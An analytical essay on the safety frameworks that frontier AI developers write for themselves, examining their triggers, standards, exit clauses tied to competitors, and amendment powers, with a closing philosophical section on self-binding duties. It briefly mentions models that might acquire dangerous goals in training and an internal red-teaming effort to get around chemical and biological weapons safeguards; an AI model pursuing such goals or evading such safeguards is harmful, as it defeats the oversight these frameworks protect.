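# Self-defined AI safety commitments and whether a developer can escape them by failing its own standard

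## What a self-defined safety commitment is made of

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents describing how they will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what they will do if a model poses one. These documents go by many names, but all can be called safety frameworks. A safety framework is an unusual set of promises because the company that makes them also writes the standard of safety, decides whether it has met that standard, and can change the text afterwards.

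A promise far simpler than any real one can show the structure. Suppose a developer announces, "We will not release a model until we judge it safe."

The *standard*, the condition the developer says must hold, is that the model be "safe", a word the developer has not defined. The *trigger*, the finding that brings the duty into force, is almost missing, because the promise covers every model the company might want to release. Real frameworks usually cover only models that cross some threshold of capability, so their heavier duties may not apply for years, if ever. The *judge* is "we", which could mean a safety team, the chief executive or the board, and those people may well disagree. The *consequence* is that the developer does not release the model, though it may still use the unsafe model internally or train a stronger one. The fifth part, the *amendment power*, is the developer's ability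 to change the promise, which the sentence doesn't mention. The developer put the promise on its own website and can replace it at any time, unless it has given up that power or a law or contract restrains it.

The words "we judge" also change what counts as breaking the promise. If the developer had promised not to release a model "until it is safe", an outsider could prove a breach by proving that the model was dangerous. Under "until we judge it safe", the outsider must instead prove that the company did not really believe the model was safe, which is much harder than proving a fact about its product. This is a self-judged clause, meaning one whose trigger, standard or end depends on what the party making the promise believes or determines.

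### If-then commitments and how they spread

Most promises in real frameworks are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the general pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development until it does.

In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model has capability X if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Y means that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice from the deployed model, and that a terrorist group is very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. A developer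 that cannot achieve Y should not deploy the model or even store it.

Here X is the trigger, Y is the standard, and not deploying or storing is the consequence. The formula leaves out who judges whether the standard is met and who can change the policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had included both when it set out the idea a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked developers to state the limits of what they could handle, the protections they would need, how they would evaluate models, and how they would respond if capabilities outpaced their protections. It also asked for accountability, meaning room for outside critique and some assurance that developers would not change the policy "in a rushed or opaque way".

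Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It said that perhaps the most notable commitment was to pause scaling, or delay deploying new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks by mid-2024.

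The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and in extreme cases to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies still assess their own risks, against thresholds they set themselves. In the text of the agreement, which the Carnegie Endowment reproduces, signatories commit to continue developing and deploying only if "they assess" that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds.

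METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled within that year. Ten of the twelve are among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. The six original signatories not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

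METR also tabulated which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six include both, and Cohere's includes neither. All twelve, however, include provisions for updating the policy.

### Why developers write the standard themselves

The simplest reason developers defined their own standards is that in 2023 there was no other standard to adopt. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that there was little discussion of the ideas in these policies before the first ones appeared. Governments could have set the thresholds at the Seoul summit, but they instead asked each company to set its own, with input from home governments "as appropriate".

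It was also unclear what an outside body would have written. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk, for linking a model's capabilities to that level, or for working out which protections would bring the risk back under it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power, where approaches to risk use explicit numerical thresholds that AI frameworks typically lack. Anthropic's first policy had a gap for the same reason. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, but Anthropic left the fourth level and above undefined because such systems were too far from the ones that existed.

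This is a decent argument for giving a company some power to amend its framework. A company that cannot yet describe a danger cannot settle the safeguards against it permanently, and a framework that nobody could revise would soon require the wrong tests. It is a weaker argument for making the company the only judge of whether its model meets the standard. Uncertainty about the right standard is, if anything, a reason to want a second opinion.

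METR, which promoted the idea, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It offered them as practice for later rules, since companies could draft and revise commitments faster than legislatures could draft and revise laws. The Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author had helped develop the idea with METR, said that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

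How much it matters that developers set their own standards depends on what a framework is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, allows that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework mainly guides a company's internal experiments in managing risk. Such wording is harder to justify if outsiders are meant to rely on the framework, and the same study found that most developers had documented no risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function with explicit responsibility for AI safety. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that developers define what safety means, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results, and that more disclosure cannot fix this because no overseer outside the company receives the disclosed facts. That seems too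 strong now that California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it is accurate as a description of the promises by themselves.

### Four ways out

A developer under the invented promise can release a model in four ways without saying that it fell short.

The company can run its tests and conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so the trigger is not reached and the duty never starts. Usually this means the commitment is working as intended, since most models do not cross the threshold. But nobody can run the decisive test, which in the weapons example would mean recruiting novices and seeing whether they succeed in building and releasing a weapon. Developers instead rely on easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. As the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, a model that fails these tests is probably not dangerous,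 but passing them does not show that a model can help a novice build and release a weapon. That leaves a wide range of results for which an honest company could decide either way.

Some companies have chosen caution inside that band. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because, Bengio and colleagues report, their internal tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. None of the three had to prove the danger was real before acting. But each company chose to treat doubt as a reason for safeguards, and a company that judges its own trigger could decide the opposite next time.

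A company can also accept that the trigger applies but conclude that it meets the standard. It adds filters, monitoring and better security, then judges the remaining risk low enough. The outcome depends on how much remaining risk counts as acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their frameworks. It also notes that some companies describe their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A standard based on marginal risk can loosen without any change to its text, because each time a rival releases a dangerous model, the baseline rises and the next model adds less risk.

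A promise may also depend on a background condition, a fact unrelated to the model in question, and lapse when that condition no longer holds. The usual condition concerns competitors. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that early commitments could contain "escape clauses" allowing a developer to stop adhering if someone outside the system is close to building more capable models. Such an exit clause ends or relaxes a duty when a stated condition holds. A serious argument for it is that if only careful companies stop, careless ones may reach the most dangerous systems first, in which case the pause will have made things worse.

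Exit clauses vary considerably in what they require of the company that uses them. Under METR's original suggestion, a developer would first have to exhaust other ways of averting the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The escape clause in the Carnegie Endowment primer is a single sentence that imposes no such duties, though its author refers readers to METR for fuller wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how frameworks have changed over time, reproduces a clause in which Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the company also judges for itself when the duty ends.

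Finally, the company can rewrite the text. Each of the other ways out requires a finding about the model, the safeguards or the competition, which critics can dispute, but a rewrite requires no such finding. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 onwards, four of them dated between February and May 2026, so any statement of what Anthropic has promised needs a date. The number of versions does not show that the policy grew weaker, and Anthropic had to revise it at some point because the 2023 version left whole safety levels blank.

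### When the developer says it fell short

All four exits let a developer maintain that it kept its word, whereas admitting failure does not. Suppose the trigger has fired, the background condition still holds and the text is unchanged, but the developer examines its safeguards and concludes that they are not good enough. Under the invented promise, this means stating that it does not judge the model safe.

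Does that admission release the developer, leave it bound, or put it in breach?

A developer might claim that it is no longer bound by its commitment because the promise only stated what it hoped to achieve, and it has now found in good faith that it cannot achieve it. On the opposing view, this admission does not change the duty, because the promise was meant for cases where the developer does not judge a model safe. Whether the developer has also breached the commitment seems to depend on what exactly it promised. A promise not to release a model until it meets a standard restricts what the developer does in the meantime, so the developer can fall short of the standard for years without breaking the promise. If the developer instead promised to have certain safeguards in place by March, it breaks that promise by missing the deadline. Some commitments add a fallback duty that applies once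 the developer has failed the main one, such as pausing, reporting the failure or repairing it, and the admission then triggers that duty.

A developer can also breach a commitment and remain bound by it, just as a borrower who breaks a loan agreement by missing a payment still owes the money.

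## How exits are worded in the frameworks now in force

AI developers write their own safety commitments, so whether a developer can escape one by failing its own standard depends on the wording, which varies a good deal. Anthropic's wording is the most intricate because its duty to delay depends on both the state of its own safeguards and the progress of its rivals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that on 12 November the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still its August risk report. Anthropic may replace this version soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the company is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

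### Anthropic's clause for when it is in the lead

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, under which a frontier developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unless other companies do too, because it worries that if only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace.

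An appendix then turns the industry list into a commitment in certain circumstances, all of which depend on competitors. In one, Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry list, that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

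Three yes-or-no questions settle whether the duty to delay begins, which makes eight combinations.

| Does a highly capable model exist, or is one imminent? | Is there clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one? | Is there a strong argument that Anthropic has contained the risk? | Does this clause require delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
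| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The clause requires delay in one of the eight combinations of its conditions, when Anthropic has a highly capable model, no strong argument for its safety, and clear evidence that rivals are far behind. Some combinations are far more likely than others, so one in eight is not the probability of a delay. Four combinations require no delay because there is no highly capable model, and two more because Anthropic has a strong argument for the model's safety. The last requires no delay because there is no clear evidence that rivals are far behind, even though Anthropic has a highly capable model without a strong safety argument, and that model may be just as dangerous as in the case that requires delay.

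If Anthropic is ahead and concludes that it has no strong argument, the clause obliges it to delay, so it cannot use that conclusion as a reason to continue. Failing the standard therefore does not release Anthropic from the commitment, though its beliefs about other companies can.

The label "highly capable" covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The clause would therefore never apply to a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research very much. For such a model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more kinds of use, and recommendations to policymakers on detecting the threat early, but it does not promise to delay.

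### What each condition takes

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies "if we conclude" that it crosses the automated-research threshold, which the company reworded in July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

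Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic" to mean that the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain in all, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

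In November 2026 it became hard to tell whether this first condition holds. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the duty to delay depends on a highly capable *model* that exists or is imminent, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

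Anthropic could therefore maintain that it has met the threshold and that the clause does not yet apply. This reading seems strained, because Anthropic says the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. "Imminently" would cover those models if Anthropic expects them within a few months, but not if it expects them in two years. METR, an outside evaluator with access to private data, has also suggested an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

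The second condition, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, is the one most likely to keep the clause from taking effect. Anthropic would have to know what other companies are about to build, but they develop their models in private and have good reason not to disclose them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

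Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. The policy leaves "soon" undefined. If a few months counts as soon, the clause does not require Anthropic to delay, whatever the state of its safeguards. The duty would apply only to a company with an unusually large lead and unusually good knowledge of its rivals.

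The third condition is demanding as written. For a model that automates AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that no team of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level designed to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. The argument must also cover malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the company's chief executive. Finally, it must show that the model did not acquire dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

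Much then depends on who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it, then inform the board. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge such arguments across the industry. Until they do, a generous assessment by the two executives could change the third answer from no to yes, which would remove the reason to delay.

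### Getting in is harder than getting out

The duty starts only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Becoming unsure of that lead is enough, so Anthropic does not need clear evidence, or even a firm belief, that a rival has caught up. Uncertainty therefore favours carrying on, both when Anthropic decides whether the duty has started and when it decides whether the duty has ended.

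The two tests also cover slightly different things, whether a rival will soon have a highly capable model and how large Anthropic's lead is, and the policy gives no number of months for either. Suppose Anthropic starts to delay when it has clear evidence of a year's lead, and three months later rumours suggest that a competitor has trained a similar model. If Anthropic thinks the rumours are probably wrong but its evidence is no longer clear, it is unclear whether the duty to delay has ended.

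If the opening condition has to hold throughout, the duty has lapsed. But then the words about a significant lead would almost never matter, because the duty would usually lapse before they applied. It makes more sense to read the clause as binding Anthropic once there is clear evidence, and for as long as it still believes it has that lead. On that reading, the truth table determines only when the duty starts, and a fourth question, about Anthropic's belief, determines when it ends. The text doesn't specify which reading is right, and the officer responsible for the policy makes the "judgment calls" on how to interpret it.

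Complying with a duty of this kind can also end it. The duty depends on Anthropic's lead, and rivals presumably keep working while Anthropic delays, so a few months of compliance reduce that lead. The delay can end without any improvement in the safeguards. Anthropic would have kept its promise throughout and would then be free, under this clause, to deploy a model for which it still had no strong argument.

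The case for this design is reasonable. A lead gives Anthropic time, and the clause commits it to use that time on safety. Once a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, further waiting protects the public much less. The weak point is the assumption that a second dangerous model adds little risk. Two companies with poor security give thieves two places to steal from, and two models with hidden flaws can go wrong in different ways. Anthropic would have to estimate the added risk in each case, and it would have a strong commercial interest in a low estimate.

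Even when the duty fully applies, it only requires a company to delay "as needed" to obtain the strong argument. The company could meet it by postponing a release by a week or by stopping training altogether, as long as it judged that delay sufficient.

### When competitors are close

In most of the cases the lead clause leaves out, rivals are near or might be. Anthropic has a separate commitment for some of these cases. It applies if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it does.

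This promise is in some ways stricter than the one for a company in the lead. Anthropic cannot end it by losing confidence in its own position, and the standard comes from other companies' practice. It would stop Anthropic from being the only careless developer. But the word "all" makes it fragile. If four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth has poor ones, the condition fails and the duty to delay ends. The same happens if the fifth company keeps its safeguards secret, because there would be no strong evidence about them.

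Anthropic makes a weaker commitment about individual improvements. If a competitor has adopted a measure that significantly reduces the risks Anthropic cares most about, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it says it will make a significant effort to match the result. However, it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

No clause in the policy requires Anthropic to pause if it has a highly capable model but no strong argument that the model is safe, at least one rival is or may be close, and at least one such rival lacks demonstrably good safeguards. This situation may also be the most likely one, given how close Amodei says the companies are. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses don't cover. In an April 2026 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to do so and had only made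 the wording clearer. Stating this freedom in writing is useful because it stops anyone from treating the listed scenarios as the only legitimate grounds for a pause, but it gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

Anthropic has since used that freedom, or something like it. In November it postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait when no clause plainly requires it to, and it would be unfair to judge the company's conduct by its minimum obligations alone. But the next delay may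 be needed when the company has more to lose by waiting, and that is when one would want a commitment.

Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is proceeding. In each report, it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds on the industry list and, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the matching standards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

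If Anthropic determines that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the two executives. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

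That approval is probably the strongest check, because it involves people other than the two executives who would otherwise make the decision. But it is required only if someone at Anthropic first decides that the marginal risk argument plays a "major" role. External review has a similar limit. Anthropic must obtain a review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The directors may therefore approve the plan before they see the criticism, unless they choose to wait.

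### Two softer promises in the same policy

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the company's security, alignment research, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic calls these "public goals" and says they are not hard commitments, so missing one does not break a commitment. However, it has promised to grade its progress openly, keep old versions of the Roadmap online, and discuss any missed goal in its next Risk Report.

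The Roadmap section also contains the policy's only sentence about lowering a target after failing to reach it. Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This addresses the worry that a company could fail its own test and then make the test easier, but the wording is weak. Anthropic promises only to try ("strive"), and only in cases where inability is the sole reason for the change ("simply because"). A company that misses a hard goal can usually find another reason. The research might have turned out less useful than expected, or the staff might have been needed for something more urgent. Both could be true and good reasons to change a plan, but an outsider would have a hard time telling them from excuses.

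The record so far mostly concerns goals that Anthropic reached. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One of them, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and stated only moderate confidence of success. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026 and published the original wording along with the result. Readers can therefore compare the result with the original goal, and they could do the same if Anthropic had weakened a goal. This makes it harder for Anthropic to weaken a goal unnoticed, although the sentence about striving does little to forbid it from doing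 so openly.

The other soft promise concerns the safeguards that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports. Anthropic will either keep its future practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. If it writes that it monitors all internal use of a model and then stops monitoring, it has not broken this promise so long as it reports the change. It breaks the promise only if it departs from the description in a noteworthy way and does not report it.

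This is a sensible way to treat technical detail, since a company shouldn't be stuck with an outdated filter because it once described the filter in a report. A duty to disclose departures is also much easier to check than a duty to be safe, because a former employee or an auditor can compare the description with what happened. But disclosure can be slow, because Anthropic will generally report deviations in the next Risk Report, which may come six months after the last one. Since a report need only cover events up to 30 days before its publication, a change made just after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. For lasting changes, Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that they do not significantly increase the risk.

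Anthropic can amend any of these clauses, hard or soft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As worded, the board could approve a change even if the trustees objected. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. Nothing in the text stops it from amending the lead clause while a delay under that clause is in effect.

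Partly for this reason, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and concludes that everything rests on trust. The first claim goes too far as a description of the wording, because "We will delay" is a commitment in the ordinary sense, even with conditions attached, and Anthropic could be caught breaking it. The point about trust is harder to dispute, because Anthropic itself determines the facts, interprets the clause and can rewrite it.

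### OpenAI's clause and the other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable protections.

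OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and assess that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

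A rival's conduct thus allows OpenAI to lower its standard, but OpenAI must still meet the lower one, whereas the duty in Anthropic's lead clause ends entirely. OpenAI's conditions are also easier to check from outside, because a competitor's release is usually public and OpenAI would plainly be in breach if it made an adjustment without announcing it. Anthropic's lead clause does not require the company to announce that it has stopped believing in its lead, although a later Risk Report might well reveal it.

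These conditions offer less protection than their number suggests, though. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be "more protective than the other developer" with weak ones, so the most careless company sets the minimum standard. The condition about overall risk is a marginal risk argument, and OpenAI carries out both assessments itself. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so it is also uncertain how long the clause will last.

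The other large developers have tended to write shorter clauses. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all issued newer versions of their frameworks since 2025, so their 2025 texts show how companies draft these promises but may no longer be in force.

Microsoft's framework has the plainest wording. The company commits to pausing development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until its mitigations catch up. The commitment has no exception for competition, and failure to mitigate a risk is the reason to stop. The framework also sets no numerical threshold or test, so Microsoft alone decides when a risk is insufficiently mitigated.

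Google DeepMind was more tentative in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that if the available mitigations were not enough, its response plan *may* involve putting deployment or further development on hold. This wording lets it keep its word whether or not it pauses. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This resembles Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, but Google DeepMind gave no scenarios in which the dependence would favour caution.

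Meta promised to stop development of a model at its highest risk level, and to withhold release at the level below. The definition of the highest level contained an exit, because a model reached it only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique, and the duty to stop development would never start, even without a separate clause about competitors.

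xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would temporarily shut down a system completely if it determined that letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. "Unjustifiably" leaves room for a large increase in risk that xAI considers justified. And the promise concerned a system already running, which is rather late to discover the problem.

These differences help explain two findings that seem to conflict. METR counted eight frameworks out of twelve with conditions for halting development, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, concludes that almost all companies fail to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause it. METR asked whether a framework contains such a condition. Stelling and colleagues used criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, which cover how a company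 identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Microsoft's sentence is a condition for halting but not a threshold, because no test result would show that Microsoft had reached it.

The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it copied the best existing practice from the other frameworks on every criterion. The gap between 35 and 52 percent is hard to attribute to immature science, because competitors had already written commitments that earned the missing points. Low scores on a demanding test don't show that a company is reckless, since a developer can be more careful in practice than on paper.

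## Whether failing one's own standard ends the duty

One objection to self-defined commitments is that a developer can set a standard, find that it has not met the standard, and treat that finding as a release from the commitment. Whether this can happen depends on where the standard appears in the sentence that states the commitment.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help people build biological weapons, and it fears that a criminal gang will steal the weights. It might publish any of these promises:

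- A flat duty: "We must secure the weights against criminal gangs by 1 March."
- A conditional duty: "If we secure the weights against criminal gangs, we must let an outside auditor inspect our security every year."
- A duty with an exit: "We must let an outside auditor inspect our security every year until we judge that we cannot secure the weights against criminal gangs."

On 1 March the developer examines its systems and honestly concludes that a gang could get in.

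If the developer made the flat promise, it has broken it. If it made the conditional promise, it has not broken it, because the duty to admit an auditor would have begun only once the weights were secure. If it made the promise with an exit and concludes that it will never be able to keep a gang out, it had to admit the auditor until now but no longer has to.

Logicians write O for "it ought to be that". If *s* stands for "the weights are secure" and *a* for "an auditor inspects", the flat duty is O(*s*) and the conditional duty is *s* → O(*a*). When *s* is false, the conditional duty implies nothing about *a*. But O(*s*) can still be true, because people can fail to do what they ought to do.

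So the objection is right about the conditional duty and the duty with an exit, but wrong about the flat duty. In the first two cases the result is perverse, because the developer with the worst security escapes the audit. The conditional promise even gives a developer that dislikes inspections a reason to leave its weights unsecured.

Real commitments often contain the word "if". In the if-then pattern that the Carnegie Endowment describes, the condition is a dangerous capability, and the protections are what the developer owes. With *c* for the capability, the commitment is *c* → O(*s*). Once the model has the capability, the duty O(*s*) is unconditional, and poor security does not make *c* false. A promise not to release a model until the developer judges it safe is similar, since an unfavourable judgement leaves the ban in place. Some frameworks contain real exits, such as Anthropic's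 clause for when it is in the lead, but the belief that ends that duty is about competitors, not Anthropic's own safeguards.

If a developer promises to secure the weights "in our own judgement", outsiders will struggle to challenge its conclusion that it has succeeded. This wording matters less if the developer concludes that it has failed. Outsiders then don't need to challenge the conclusion, because the only party entitled to judge has declared the breach.

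### Whether a promise can bind the company that wrote it

Another objection to the flat duty is that the developer wrote it and can rewrite it, so perhaps it never bound the developer at all. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued this about the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a state's laws. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes infers that he was free even before he repealed it, because "he is free, that can be free when he will".

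The philosopher Marcus Singer made this into a general argument in 1959, and Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* sets it out in three premises. Anyone who is owed a duty has a corresponding right. The holder of that right can waive it, which releases whoever had the duty. Nobody can release himself from an obligation. These premises conflict if a person owes a duty to himself, because he could then release himself by waiving his own right. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he thought people who "promise themselves" something are only expressing a firm resolve.

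On this view, a safety framework would also be a statement of resolve. A developer that failed its own standard might disappoint people but would wrong nobody, like someone who gives up on a New Year's resolution.

Muñoz adopts a reply from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that Hobbes had confused being able to get free with already being free. The sovereign can repeal a law, but it binds him until he does. Connie Rosati makes the same point about promises. The person who receives a promise can usually waive it at any time, but the promise binds until then. Hobbes himself supports this reply when he writes, shortly before the passage about the sovereign's freedom, that "a law is not abrogated, but by another law", which implies that a sovereign who merely breaks his own law has not repealed it.

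Muñoz also shows that Hobbes's maxim is not a truth of logic. He writes it as ◊◊*p* → ◊*p*, where the diamond means "permissibly", so it means that anything one may make permissible is already permissible. His counterexample is a law against baking birthday cakes that lets people petition for an exception. Someone without an exception may petition for one and, once it is granted, may bake. Until then, baking is illegal, so ◊◊*p* is true and ◊*p* is false. Similarly, a developer that may amend its framework, but misses a 1 March deadline and only changes it on 2 March, has acted without permission, like someone who bakes before getting an exception.

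Muñoz accepts, as a drawback of this defence, that a duty a person can easily waive gives that person no reason to do what it requires. A law against littering gives Hobbes's sovereign no reason not to litter, only a reason to change the law before he litters. By the same reasoning, an easily amended framework would give a developer no reason to secure its weights, only a reason to publish an amendment before the deadline. Paul Schofield, another philosopher in this debate, compares a person who owes waivable duties to herself to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

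Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, rejects both the concession and the comparison. He argues that a duty must give a reason to comply, because it makes no sense to blame people for something they had sufficient reason to do. He also thinks waivable duties to oneself can give such reasons, since releasing oneself is harder than turning a key. One account he draws on, by Yuliya Kanygina, requires a release to express the person's considered commitments. On this account, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who does the same has released himself if he first carefully weighed the risk against a possible breakthrough.

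If Schaab is right, how firmly a framework binds its developer depends partly on how hard it is to amend. The handcuff comparison seems fair if one executive can change the text in an afternoon, but less fair if a change needs a board vote, published reasons and a waiting period, because the developer might then be unable to release itself from the promise and has to plan on keeping it.

It is also doubtful that the developer owes the duty to itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. He owes the promise to the friend, even though it concerns what he himself wears. Similarly, a developer's promise may concern its own security, but the developer announces its framework to the public, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments also made theirs to governments. If the developer owes its promise to them, Singer's premise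 that no one can release himself counts against the developer. Hobbes limited his conclusion to someone who "is bound to himself only".

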